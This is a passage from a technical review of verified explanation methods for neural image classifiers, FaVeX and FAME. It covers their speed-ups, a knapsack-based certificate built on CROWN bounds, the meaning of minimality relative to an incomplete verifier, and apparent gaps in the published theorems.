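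Most of the gain comes from the restricted attack, which made the search 2.5 times as fast on digits and 4 to 6 times as fast on the other images. It saved 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per kept pixel, which is plausible if a quick attack now settles queries that used to need the solver or a long search. Reusing cases made the search 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast on the two networks where it applied, close to the expected gain from skipping the intermediate cases. Switching to single features cut the time from 56 to 26 seconds on FC-10x2 for GTSRB and by 17 to 18 percent on digits.

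None of this noticeably changed the reasons. On four of the five rows, every method gave the same average size. On FC-50x2 for GTSRB, the averages ranged from 286.99 to 287.02 pixels, a total difference of three pixels over 100 images. Differences this small suggest that timeouts rarely affected the outcome on these networks.

### Speed on the convolutional networks

The experiments on CNN-3 and CNN-7 use a variant of FaVeX in which an undecided feature stays in the reason but continues to vary in later queries. The averages cover ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

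| Network and images | ε | Kept | One by one | Binary search | + reused cases | + restricted attack | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 32% | 1,164.89 | 1,026.67 | 1,040.82 | 727.94 | **612.75** |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45% | 1,287.96 | 1,367.25 | 1,374.40 | 1,334.00 | **1,150.82** |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 58% | 7,979.61 | 9,165.06 | 9,116.13 | 5,406.70 | **4,446.53** |
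| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 72% | 6,868.53 | 8,284.12 | 8,231.01 | 8,304.52 | **6,532.98** |

The gains are much smaller here. Compared with the plain loop, FaVeX cut the time by 47 and 44 percent on digits, but only by 11 and 5 percent on photographs. With three images and no reported spread, the 5 percent could easily be chance. (The paper's "speed-ups up to 67% and 79%" on digits compare FaVeX with the faster of the two older methods and measure the increase in speed, so 79 percent corresponds to a 44 percent cut in time.)

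Binary search was slower than the plain loop in three of these four rows. Across both tables, it was faster whenever at most 34 percent of the pixels were kept and slower whenever 45 percent or more were. The slowdown grew with the share of kept pixels, from 6 percent on CNN-3 for CIFAR-10 to 15 and 21 percent on CNN-7. When necessary pixels are this common, nearly every group contains one, so most group queries fail. Some of the failed queries are repeats. If the verifier frees the first half of a failed group, the query on the second half covers the same region as the failed group query, and the published pseudocode does not skip it.

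Switching to single features avoids most of these failures, and it is the only one of the three accelerations that helped in all four rows. On both photograph benchmarks, binary search with the other two accelerations was slower than the plain loop, and adding the switch made it slightly faster than the loop.

Reusing cases changed the times by less than 1.5 percent in either direction. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs. In a network with 100 ReLUs, splitting on the same few may settle one query after another, but with tens or hundreds of thousands, a split that helped with one query is unlikely to help with the next. Another probable cause is that FaVeX discards the saved cases after a timeout on a single feature. On CNN-7, about 250 pixels per digit ended up undecided, so there were often no saved cases to reuse.

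Varying the cap k supports this explanation. On FC-50x2 for GTSRB, an explanation took 41 seconds with a cap of 25 cases, 29 with a cap of 500 and 30 with no cap. On CNN-3 for MNIST, the lowest cap was the fastest, taking 613 seconds with 25 cases, compared with 629 with 500 and 786 with no cap. De Palma and colleagues call FaVeX "relatively insensitive" to k, which is fair for the other benchmarks, where the times differed by at most 10 percent.

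On CNN-7 for MNIST, the restricted attack cut the time by 41 percent and raised the number of pixels with a counterexample from 151 to 196. On CIFAR-10, it changed the time and the number of counterexamples by at most about 3 percent on both networks. De Palma and colleagues do not discuss this difference, but the ordinary attacks may already have found nearly all the counterexamples an attack could find on CIFAR-10.

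The time limit cannot be the only reason queries stayed undecided. On CNN-3 for MNIST, FaVeX left an average of 94 pixels undecided in 613 seconds. Even if it had spent all that time on those pixels, each would have received an average of 6.5 seconds, far below either time limit. The verifier must have stopped before the time limit on many of them. The paper mentions a cap on the number of splits as an alternative to a time limit but does not state whether these runs used one.

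### What limits the method

De Palma and colleagues restrict their claims to feedforward ReLU networks, which are comparatively easy to verify, and tested only image classifiers. They expect similar behaviour on other kinds of data, though text may need substantial changes because words are discrete. They also used only one verifier, and they expect the same trends with others but have not shown this.

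FaVeX took an average of 74 minutes to compute an explanation for CNN-7, which has 17 million parameters, on a digit and 109 minutes on a photograph. De Palma and colleagues point out that many real applications use much larger networks. Both convolutional networks had been trained for provable robustness, at ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and this training makes bounds tighter. A network of the same size with ordinary training would probably leave many more queries undecided at the same radius.

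## March 2026: freeing many features from one set of linear bounds

FaVeX and VeriX+ both try to free features in groups. When a group fails, the verifier's answer doesn't show which features caused the failure, so the search can only halve the group and try again. Proving that each feature can be freed on its own isn't enough to free them together, because changing several at once can still change the class.

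Besides a yes or no, CROWN produces a linear function of the input that bounds the margin, and the function's coefficients limit how much each feature can contribute to a change of class. Boumazouza and colleagues built FAME on these coefficients and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. FAME calculates the most that each feature could reduce the margin, then frees as many features as it can without their combined reductions using up the margin, sometimes hundreds at once.

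### A certificate for a whole group

Let p be the predicted class and i a competing class. The prediction holds as long as fᵢ − fₚ, the competitor's lead, stays below zero for every i. CROWN provides weights Wᵢ and a constant wᵢ such that

fᵢ(x′) − fₚ(x′) ≤ Wᵢ·x′ + wᵢ for every allowed x′.

This is the earlier bound on the margin with the signs reversed, computed once for each competing class. At the actual input x, the right-hand side equals the baseline bᵢ = Wᵢ·x + wᵢ. Moving feature j by up to ε can raise it by at most

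cᵢⱼ = ε·|Wᵢⱼ|,

which is the cost of freeing j with respect to class i. (The cost can be smaller if the feature reaches the end of its range before it has moved by ε.) For a group A of features, the certificate is

Φ(A) is the largest value of bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ over all competing classes i, where the sum runs over the features j in A.

If Φ(A) ≤ 0, FAME can free the whole group A, and the remaining features form a sufficient reason. The inequality should be strict, because at Φ(A) = 0 the bound still allows a tie between two classes.

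Adding the features' separate worst-case effects is sound, unlike merging separate proofs, because the effects all come from the same linear function, which is valid even when every feature in A moves at once. CROWN accounts for the interactions inside the network when it computes the function's weights and constant. A linear function has no interactions between its inputs, so its worst case is the sum of the individual worst cases.

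The three-input network from the discussion of parallel tests shows this in numbers. Its margin is 0.75 + ReLU(x₁ + x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), at the input (0, 0, 0) with ε = 1, and x₁ and x₃ are harmless alone but not together. Keep x₂ at 0 and let the other two features vary. With slope a for the lower line of the first ReLU, CROWN's bound is

g ≥ 0.25 + (a − 0.5)·x₁ + a·x₃.

The margin allows freed features to lower the bound by at most 0.25 in total. Freeing x₁ does not lower it when the slope a is 0.5, and freeing x₃ does not lower it when a = 0, so each feature can be freed on its own with a suitable slope. But one set of bounds has only one slope, and freeing both features lowers the bound by |a − 0.5| + a, which is at least 0.5 for every a. The certificate therefore never frees both. Combining the reduction for x₁ from one set of bounds with the reduction for x₃ from another would wrongly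 free them both.

No feature contributes a negative amount to the total, so if a group passes the certificate, every smaller group within it passes with the same bounds. An example in the FAME appendix contradicts this, with two features that each fail the certificate alone but pass it together. That can happen only if CROWN computes new bounds between the tests.

### Choosing features under several budgets

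The amount −bᵢ is a budget: it is what the freed features may cost in total before the bound stops ruling out class i. A ten-class network has nine budgets, and a group has to stay within all of them. FAME looks for the largest such group:

maximise the number of features in A, subject to Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ −bᵢ for every competing class i.

This is a knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding certain limits. With two classes there is only one limit, and the best solution is to add features in order of how much of it they use, smallest first, until the next one would exceed it. With more classes the problem is NP-hard, because a feature that uses little of the limit for one competing class can use much of the limit for another. A MILP solver can still handle moderately sized cases. The MILP has only one yes-or-no variable per feature and one inequality per competing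 class, and no longer encodes the network.

FAME normally uses a simpler greedy rule. For each feature, it divides the cost for each competing class by that class's budget and keeps the largest ratio. It then goes through the features from the smallest ratio to the largest, frees each one that still fits all the budgets, and skips the others. Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three features and two competing classes, whose budgets are 10 and 20.

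| Feature | Cost, class 1 | Cost, class 2 | Share of budget 1 | Share of budget 2 | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The rule frees feature 3 first, which leaves budgets of 7 and 17. It then frees feature 1, which leaves 5 and 9. Feature 2 needs 7 from the class 1 budget, but only 5 remains, so it stays in the reason. The certificate for the freed pair is the larger of −10 + 5 and −20 + 11, which is −5. Freeing all three features would give the larger of 2 and −5, which is above zero. No method could therefore free more than two features here, although any pair would have fitted.

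The rule can also miss the best group of features. For example, three features might use (5, 5), (6, 0) and (0, 6) from two budgets of 10. The rule frees the first feature because its largest share of either budget is 50%, compared with 60% for each of the others. That leaves 5 in each budget, so neither of the other features fits. Freeing those two instead would have used only 6 from each budget.

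The calculation that produces the bounds also produces all the costs, so choosing the group adds little to the running time. One such calculation can replace a long series of group queries in VeriX+.

### Limiting how many features vary at once

The certificate is useless if a baseline is above zero, because then even the empty group fails. This happens easily. When all three features vary in the three-input example, both ReLUs receive inputs in [−2, 2], and CROWN's lower bound on the margin at the input itself is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, although the true margin there is 0.75. FAME then cannot free x₃, even with slope 0, where x₃ adds nothing to the baseline. The bounds have to hold for every allowed input, and letting all the features vary makes them too loose to prove anything.

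FAME therefore computes the bounds for a smaller set of inputs, in which at most m features differ from their actual values, each by up to ε. These can be any of the features, so the bounds are valid for every group of up to m features.

With m = 1 in the example, each ReLU receives an input in [−1, 1]. With slope 0, the bound becomes

g ≥ 0.25 − 0.5·x₁ − 0.5·x₂.

The budget is now 0.25, x₃ costs nothing and the other two cost 0.5 each, so FAME frees x₃. (CROWN's usual rule would choose slope 1 and free nothing. Slope 0 is equally valid, and this is one reason why optimised slopes could help FAME.)

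For a digit image, a limit of this kind covers about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels. Computing a bound doesn't require checking each one, because the worst case of a linear function is its value at the actual input plus the m largest worst-case changes from single features. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), whose verifier *FocusBranch* handles attacks that change only a few pixels, credit this formula to a software library that extends CROWN to arbitrary network structures. Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020) introduced the library in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. The calculation applies the formula at every layer, so the limit also narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons, which tightens the lines around each ReLU.

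Using only each pixel's range would lose this benefit. Any pixel may be among the m that move, so each one keeps its full range, and together these ranges form the original region in which every pixel can move. The limited set is also not convex. With m = 1, two inputs that each change a different pixel are allowed, but the point halfway between them changes both pixels, so it is not allowed. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) described the smallest convex region that contains such a set and showed how to compute bounds over exactly that region. These bounds were much tighter than bounds over the full ranges, and they made an existing few-pixel verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

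Deng and colleagues find that bounds of this type are too loose on their own when more than a few pixels can change, so FocusBranch splits the problem into cases. But they let each pixel take any brightness, whereas in FAME's main experiments a pixel's brightness changes by at most 1 or 5 percent of the range. With such small changes, one set of bounds can cover hundreds of pixels changing at once.

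### Repeated rounds

The choice of m involves a trade-off. A small m gives tight bounds but frees at most m features, while a large m permits a large group but may leave no budget to pay for it. FAME tries different values and keeps the largest group it finds. It then starts again with tighter bounds:

1. Begin with an empty set A of free features.
2. For each m from 1 up to the number of features not yet free, compute bounds for inputs in which everything in A may vary and at most m other features may vary too. Apply the greedy rule to find a group of up to m further features.
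3. Add the largest of these groups to A and return to step 2. Stop when no value of m frees anything.
4. Test the remaining features individually with CROWN, and free those that pass.

Recomputing the bounds helps because FAME has already chosen some of the features to free. Suppose eight features can each shift a neuron's input by 0.1 and two others can each shift it by 1. Bounds for freeing the eight weak features in one step have to allow for any eight of the ten moving. The worst case includes both strong ones, for a shift of 2 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.6. If earlier rounds have already freed seven of the weak features, the bounds for freeing one more have to allow for only those seven and any one other, a shift of at most 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. The two lines that bound the ReLU are closer together over this narrower range, which leaves a larger budget.

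In the three-input example, the next round frees no more features. With x₃ free and m = 1, the bound is the same as before, and freeing either x₁ or x₂ would exceed the budget. With m = 2, the baseline fails again. The individual tests also fail, so FAME returns {x₁, x₂}, a minimal reason.

After the first round, the new bounds must still account for the features that are already free. The published pseudocode starts each round with an empty group and, read literally, counts only how much the newly freed features can lower the margin. Suppose the linear margin is 1 and two features can each lower it by 0.6. One round frees one of them, and if the next round ignored its effect, it would free the other as well, although together they can change the class. The pseudocode also checks the limit of m before adding a feature rather than after, so a group can end up with m + 1 members, one more than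 the bounds cover. Both problems are easy to correct, and the proof for the last step assumes that the certificate covers everything freed so far, but the guarantee depends on the software handling both correctly.

### Where an order still comes in

Boumazouza and colleagues present removing the traversal order as FAME's main contribution. They argue that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. This argument is weaker against VeriX+ than against an order based on human intuition, because VeriX+ also calculates its order from bounds and needs no prior knowledge.

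FAME needs no feature order in advance for the group rounds. Its greedy rule calculates one from the costs, then frees the features in that order until the budgets run out. This order has two advantages over the one in VeriX+. FAME recalculates it after every round to account for the features already freed, while VeriX+ sorts the features once. The costs also take each competing class into account, not just the predicted class's score.

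The claim holds for the groups but not for the complete method. The individual tests in step 4 use a traversal order, which the pseudocode lists as an input, and a different order can lead to a different reason. The exact solver that can follow FAME also uses an order, the bound-based one that VeriX+ introduced.

The main text and the appendix also describe step 4 differently. The main text mentions the group testing of VeriX+ with CROWN in place of Marabou, while the appendix describes a loop that goes back to the first remaining feature after every success. This loop can test the same features many times, so the number of CROWN calls can grow with the square of the number of features. If 300 features remain and 100 are removable, the worst case is about 25,000 calls. Boumazouza and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, because many features pass early and CROWN can test many at the same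 time.

### Greedy rule, exact knapsack and repeated rounds

The main experiments use four small fully connected (FC) and convolutional (CNN) networks from the VeriX+ work, with the same radii of 5 percent for MNIST and 1 percent for GTSRB. All runs used an Apple M2 Pro processor. Each dataset contributed 100 images, and the averages exclude those for which the empty set was sufficient.

The next table compares the greedy rule with a MILP solver that finds the best group. Each entry gives the average size of the reason and the average time.

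| Network | One round, greedy | One round, MILP | Repeated rounds, greedy | Repeated rounds, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 448.37 in 0.35 s | 441.05 in 4.40 s | 225.14 in 8.78 s | 229.73 in 14.30 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 190.29 in 0.51 s | 181.24 in 5.59 s | 122.09 in 5.60 s | 124.90 in 12.35 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 243.18 in 0.97 s | 236.85 in 9.68 s | 332.74 in 5.26 s | 331.84 in 12.28 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 379.34 in 1.35 s | 372.66 in 12.45 s | 322.42 in 7.42 s | 322.42 in 17.63 s |

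In a single round, the greedy rule left 6 to 9 more features in the reason than the MILP solver and was 9 to 13 times as fast. On the convolutional MNIST network, it freed nearly 600 of 784 pixels in half a second. With repeated rounds, the greedy rule gave slightly smaller reasons than the MILP solver on both MNIST networks. This can happen because the solver finds the best group only for the current round, and freeing a different group may give better bounds in the next. There seems to be little reason to use the MILP solver here.

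Repeated rounds halved the average size of the reasons on the fully connected MNIST network and reduced it by 36 percent on the convolutional one. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute this to the repeated tightening of the bounds. But their algorithm for repeated rounds also ends with the individual tests, so the table doesn't show how much each step contributed. In a separate comparison, the reasons tended to be smaller with the limit on how many features vary than without it.

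On the fully connected GTSRB network, repeated rounds gave worse results than a single round, with the average reason growing from 243 to 333 features. This couldn't happen for the same images if every first round tried all values of m and kept the largest group, because the first round would free at least as many features as the single round, and later rounds can only free more. The running times suggest that the experiments didn't run this full search. On the fully connected MNIST network, repeated rounds took only 25 times as long as one round, although a full search would try up to 784 values of m in the first round alone. The runs may have tried only some values and missed the best one, or the two averages may cover different images. The paper doesn't discuss the increase.

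### FAME against VeriX+

Boumazouza and colleagues claim "consistent gains in both explanation size and runtime" over VeriX+. Their comparison includes FAME alone, with repeated rounds and the greedy rule, and FAME followed by VeriX+, which uses Marabou to remove any unnecessary features that FAME left in the explanation.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280.16 in 13.87 s | 225.14 in 8.78 s | 224.41 in 13.72 s |
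| MNIST, CNN | 159.78 in 56.72 s | 122.09 in 5.60 s | 113.53 in 33.75 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 313.42 in 56.18 s | 332.74 in 5.26 s | 332.66 in 9.26 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338.28 in 185.03 s | 322.42 in 7.42 s | 322.42 in 138.12 s |

FAME alone was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks. It did best on the convolutional GTSRB network, where it was 25 times as fast and its reasons were 5 percent smaller. Its reasons were 20 and 24 percent smaller on the two networks for digits, but 6 percent larger on the fully connected GTSRB network.

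FAME can give smaller reasons than VeriX+ even though it doesn't guarantee that they are minimal, because the size of a minimal reason depends on which features the search freed first. FAME chose these features better than VeriX+ on three networks and worse on the fourth, the fully connected GTSRB network. Running the exact solver afterwards couldn't undo the worse choice, because the solver only removes features from the reason and never puts one back. It lowered the average reason size only from 332.74 to 332.66, compared with 313.42 for VeriX+ alone.

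The 25-fold speed-up also compares methods with different guarantees, since only VeriX+ returns minimal reasons. Adding the exact solver to FAME raises the time on the convolutional GTSRB network from 7 to 138 seconds, which makes the combination 1.3 times as fast as VeriX+ alone. On the fully connected MNIST network, the two take almost the same time. On the other two networks, the combination is 1.7 and 6 times as fast.

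The table doesn't include a run of VeriX+ with CROWN instead of Marabou. FAME differs from VeriX+ both in how it chooses groups and in which verifier it uses, and bound propagation alone would already save much of the time. Without that run, it's hard to tell how much of FAME's speed comes from the certificate and the knapsack, and how much from giving up exact answers.

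## What minimality means when the verifier is incomplete

Boumazouza and colleagues call the sets that FAME returns "formal abstract minimal explanations". The word "abstract" matters because CROWN can show that a feature is removable but never that it is needed. FAME keeps any feature that CROWN fails to show is removable, so, as they acknowledge, "minimality is relative to the verifier".

### Sufficient, relatively minimal and minimal

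A sufficient reason is minimal relative to a verifier if that verifier cannot prove that any single kept feature can be removed. This is weaker than true minimality, which requires that a counterexample exists for each kept feature.

In the two-input example, {x₁, x₂} is minimal relative to IBP but not relative to α-CROWN, which frees x₁ and leaves the true minimal reason, {x₂}.

Minimality as Bassan and colleagues define it depends only on the network, the input and the radius. Relative minimality also depends on the verifier and its settings, so a set can lose it when the verifier gets a longer time limit or a faster graphics processor. It can also be hard to tell whether a reason is minimal or only relatively minimal. In VeriX+, Wu and colleagues treat "unknown" from Marabou like a counterexample and keep the feature. The finished reason doesn't show which pixels were kept because of a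 counterexample and which were kept because Marabou returned "unknown".

A weaker verifier does not always give a larger reason. In the earlier example with a margin of 1, features b, c and d can lower the margin by up to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. If b is tested first, an exact verifier frees it and then has to keep c and d. A verifier whose bound is always 0.15 below the true minimum cannot free b, because its bound is −0.05, but it then frees c and d. The result is {b}, which is smaller than {c, d} and also happens to be minimal, although this verifier cannot prove that it is.

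### Proving a larger query after failing a smaller one

One pass of the deletion loop is enough with an exact verifier, because its counterexamples stay valid. For one pass to be enough with an incomplete verifier, a verifier that cannot prove a query must also be unable to prove any larger one. IBP meets this condition because widening an input interval never narrows the intervals in later layers. One pass with IBP therefore gives a reason that is minimal relative to IBP.

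CROWN lacks the property because its slopes depend on the region. Take a network with a single hidden ReLU and the margin

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.2 + ReLU(0.6 − x₁ − 0.3·x₂).

Both features are 0 at the input, the lowest value they can take. Like black pixels, they can only rise, here by up to ε = 1. The margin is never below 0.2, so neither feature has to stay. CROWN gives these answers:

| Free features | Input range of the ReLU | Slope of the lower line | Lower bound on g | Answer |
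|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [−0.4, 0.6] | 1 | −0.2 | unknown |
| x₂ | [0.3, 0.6] | none needed | 0.5 | proved |
| x₁ and x₂ | [−0.7, 0.6] | 0 | 0.2 | proved |

A loop that tests x₁ first keeps it, then frees x₂ and returns {x₁}. But once x₂ is free, CROWN can verify the prediction with x₁ free too. Freeing x₂ made the negative part of the ReLU's input range longer than the positive part, so CROWN's rule switched to slope 0, which gives a better bound on this margin.

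*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes the same switch in DeepPoly and notes that a small change in a neuron's bounds can greatly change the output bounds. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) treats the DeepPoly and CROWN analyses as equivalent. α-CROWN would avoid the problem in this example, because it proves the query for x₁ once the slope it optimizes falls below 0.5. But tools usually stop after a fixed number of gradient steps, which may not be enough for every query.

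Time limits can cause the same failure. Branch and bound uses a heuristic to choose its splits, and it may choose better ones for a slightly larger region. In FaVeX, a query can also succeed because it starts from cases saved during an earlier search. The verifier's answer then depends on earlier searches, whereas De Palma and colleagues define a verifier as a fixed function of the query.

If the verifier's answers are repeatable, a simple remedy is to run the loop again on the kept features until a whole pass frees none of them. The last step of FAME has this effect because it restarts after every success. The DeepPoly version of VeriX made a single pass, so its reasons may not have been minimal even relative to DeepPoly.

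### Features that CROWN can free only together

Repeating the loop still leaves out some reductions. Change one weight in the example, so that the margin is

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.2 + ReLU(0.6 − x₁ − x₂).

When only one feature is free, the ReLU's input lies in [−0.4, 0.6], CROWN chooses slope 1, and the bound is −0.2. When both are free, the input lies in [−1.4, 0.6], CROWN chooses slope 0, and the bound is 0.2. CROWN cannot prove that either feature can be freed alone, so {x₁, x₂} is minimal relative to CROWN, yet CROWN can prove that the empty set is sufficient. This cannot happen with an exact verifier, because if the prediction holds with both features free, it also holds with only one free.

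The same thing happens in the FAME appendix example mentioned earlier, where Boumazouza and colleagues assume a baseline b and two features with costs c₁ and c₂, such that

b + c₁ > 0,  b + c₂ > 0,  but b + c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0.

The example works only if CROWN recomputes the bounds for each group, because with one set of bounds c₂ would have to be negative, and costs can't be negative. In the network above, b is −0.8 and the cost is 1 when only one feature is free. When both are free, the recomputed bounds give b = −0.2 and both costs are zero.

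FAME's group rounds would free both features here because they use bounds that let two features vary. In general, FAME guarantees only that CROWN cannot free one more feature. For a version that always finds the largest group the bounds allow, the appendix claims that no larger set of free features would pass the certificate. The argument depends on the assumption that a group that passes with bounds computed for that group alone also passes with bounds that let any m features vary, but the latter bounds cover more inputs and can be looser.

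### Letting undecided features vary

For the larger networks in the FaVeX experiments, De Palma and colleagues use a definition that records what the verifier could not decide. A "verifier-optimal robust explanation" divides the features into invariants (R), counterfactuals (C) and unknowns (U), and the explanation consists of C and U together. The definition has three conditions:

1. The verifier proves that all of R can vary, and it fails to prove this once any single feature from C or U varies as well.
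2. The verifier is undecided when R and U vary together.
3. For each feature in C, the verifier finds a counterexample when that feature varies together with R and U.

With a complete verifier there are no unknowns, and the explanation is an ordinary minimal reason. (Condition 2 then has to be waived, since the verifier has already proved the query for R alone.)

To compute such an explanation, FaVeX adds each undecided feature to U and lets it vary in later queries, whereas the standard loop fixes its value again.

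The change makes counterexamples much easier to find. Suppose 20 features can each lower a margin of 0.95 by 0.1, and the verifier's bound is always 0.3 below the true minimum. The standard loop frees six features, then fails to verify freeing any of the other 14. It finds no counterexamples either, because with seven features free the true margin is still at least 0.25. The new version also frees six, but then leaves three more undecided and lets them vary. With those nine varying, the margin can fall to 0.05, so varying any one of the remaining 11 as well can change the class.

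De Palma and colleagues compared the two definitions on CNN-3 and CNN-7, using the same time limit and pixel order for both definitions. They averaged the results over ten images for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7.

| Network and images | ε | Explanation | Kept | With counterexample | Undecided | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | standard | 247.80 | 0 | 247.80 | 2,689.77 |
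| | | verifier-optimal | 254.70 | 160.30 | 94.40 | 612.75 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 461.00 | 0 | 461.00 | 8,984.10 |
| | | verifier-optimal | 462.10 | 210.40 | 251.70 | 1,150.82 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | standard | 452.00 | 0 | 452.00 | 14,317.57 |
| | | verifier-optimal | 456.66 | 207.33 | 249.33 | 4,446.53 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | standard | 730.67 | 0 | 730.67 | 25,487.29 |
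| | | verifier-optimal | 733.33 | 467.00 | 266.33 | 6,532.98 |

On CNN-7 for MNIST, the new method took 74 minutes per digit, compared with almost four hours for the standard method. It found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels it kept, while the standard method found none for its 452. Across the four benchmarks, the new method was 3 to 8 times as fast. The speedup makes sense because a counterexample ends a query at once, while the standard method took around half a minute for each pixel it kept on CNN-7 and still left the query undecided.

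The explanations grew by less than 3 percent, which is less than one might expect. After the first unknown, every later query contains one that the verifier has already failed to prove. A verifier like IBP, which never proves a larger query after failing a smaller one, therefore cannot free any more features. The standard loop can still free more because it puts the undecided feature back. In these experiments, it freed an average of only one to seven more pixels, presumably because the pixel order had placed nearly all the provably removable pixels before the first unknown.

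### What the counterexamples show

In an ordinary minimal reason, each kept feature has a counterexample that changes only that feature and the free ones, so the feature is needed as long as the rest of the reason stays fixed. In a verifier-optimal explanation, a counterexample may also change the unknowns, even though they belong to the explanation and its guarantee holds them fixed. The counterexample for a feature i in C therefore shows only that R, U and i cannot all be free. Fixing one of the unknowns might make i removable.

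What we can conclude from C depends on whether R and U can safely vary together, which the verifier left undecided. If they can, C alone is a sufficient reason. It is also minimal, because freeing any of its features as well allows a counterexample. In the 20-feature example, the 11 features in C are a true minimal reason, but the verifier cannot prove it. If R and U can safely vary together on CNN-7, about 207 pixels are enough to fix the prediction for a digit, less than half of the 457 in the explanation.

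If R and U cannot safely vary together, some change to them alone flips the class, so a counterexample for i may not depend on changing i. The definition doesn't require checking this, but one extra run of the network can help, by computing the class of the counterexample with i reset to its actual value. If the original class returns, changing i made the difference at that input. If it doesn't, the verifier has missed a counterexample for R and U.

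De Palma and colleagues call counterfactuals more important to the classification than unknowns, and in their example images the counterfactual pixels suggest how one digit could turn into another. But whether a feature is labelled a counterfactual or an unknown also depends on the order of testing. On CIFAR-10, they found noticeably fewer counterfactuals with the α-CROWN order than with other orders, although the total size of the explanations barely changed. A feature tested early is more likely to be an unknown simply because fewer other features vary at that point.

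### A gap in the correctness theorem

De Palma and colleagues state a theorem that FaVeX always returns an explanation meeting all three conditions. Their introductory example seems to contradict it. It uses the breast cancer network with nine features, a radius of 0.6, and the order x₁ to x₉.

| Feature tested | Standard loop | With unknowns varying |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to x₅ | proved, freed | proved, freed |
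| x₆ | counterexample | counterexample |
| x₇ | timeout, fixed again | timeout, keeps varying |
| x₈ | proved, freed | counterexample |
| x₉ | timeout | counterexample |

When unknowns are allowed to vary, the invariants are x₁ to x₅, the only unknown is x₇, and the counterfactuals are x₆, x₈ and x₉. Condition 1 requires the verifier to fail when x₈ varies together with the invariants, but the verifier proved that exact query in the standard run. The counterexample for x₈ must therefore change x₇, and it shows only that x₇ and x₈ cannot both join the five invariants.

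The December 2025 preprint already contained the example, and the version published at ECOOP 2026 still contains both the example and the theorem. The published proof covers the three conditions in one sentence, which claims that they hold "by construction". Condition 1 does not hold by construction, because once there is an unknown, the algorithm never tests a feature with only the invariants free.

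The three-input network from the discussion of parallel tests shows the same effect in a case small enough to check by hand. Its margin is 0.75 + ReLU(x₁ + x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), at the input (0, 0, 0) with ε = 1. Let the verifier be IBP plus an attack that finds any counterexample there is, and test x₁, then x₃, then x₂:

1. With x₁ free, IBP's bound is −0.25, but the true margin is always 0.75 and no counterexample exists. So x₁ becomes an unknown and keeps varying.
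2. With x₁ and x₃ free, x₁ = 1 and x₃ = −1 change the class. So x₃ becomes a counterfactual.
3. With x₁ and x₂ free, x₂ = 1 changes the class even if x₁ stays at 0. So x₂ becomes a counterfactual as well.

The explanation is the entire input, and there are no invariants. Yet when only x₃ is free, IBP's bound is 0.75, which proves that x₃ can vary. Conditions 2 and 3 hold, but condition 1 fails. With the same verifier and order, the standard loop fixes x₁ again after the first query, frees x₃ and returns {x₁, x₂}, a minimal reason. IBP never proves a larger query after failing a smaller one, so inconsistent slopes or time limits cannot be the cause.

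Condition 2 can also fail when the verifier sometimes proves a larger query. If it proves that a new feature can vary together with R and U, it has also proved that all the unknowns can be free. But the pseudocode adds only the new feature to R and leaves the unknowns in the explanation. Moving them to R as well would be a simple correction and would make the explanation smaller.

This does not affect sufficiency, because features still enter R only through proofs. Only the theorem's claim about minimality relative to the verifier fails, and the standard loop's small advantage in the experiments suggests that this affects few pixels in practice.

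### How many features CROWN leaves behind

An exact solver can measure what an incomplete verifier missed by trying to remove more features from its result. In FAME, an attack first looks for a counterexample for each remaining feature, with only that feature and the already free ones varying. Marabou then tests the features for which the attack found none. Boumazouza and colleagues report these averages for their four small networks:

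| Network | Size after CROWN | Removed by exact refinement | "Candidate set" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 225.14 | 0.73 | 44.21 |
| MNIST, CNN | 122.09 | 8.56 | 104.09 |
| GTSRB, FC | 332.74 | 0.08 | 11.93 |
| GTSRB, CNN | 322.42 | 0 | 219.57 |

Exact refinement with Marabou removed 7 percent of the features on the convolutional MNIST network and at most 0.3 percent on the other three. The reasons found with CROWN were therefore close to minimal on these networks, assuming that Marabou decided nearly every query. Frequent timeouts could also explain why so few features were removed, but refinement added less than a second per candidate on average, which suggests that long timeouts were rare.

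Boumazouza and colleagues report an average "distance to minimality" of 44.21 and 104.09 on the two MNIST networks. They define this distance as the number of irrelevant features that FAME failed to free, but by that definition the averages should be 0.73 and 8.56. The results table lists the larger figures under "candidate-set", so they probably count the features that the attack left undecided. Refinement was slowest on the network with the most candidates and fastest on the one with the fewest, which fits this reading.

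The candidate count is an upper limit on how many features an exact solver could still remove, because the attack has shown that every other kept feature is needed. This limit can be very loose. On the convolutional GTSRB network, there were 220 candidates and the solver removed none of them. Boumazouza and colleagues used an attack with a single gradient step, and a stronger attack would probably have left fewer candidates.

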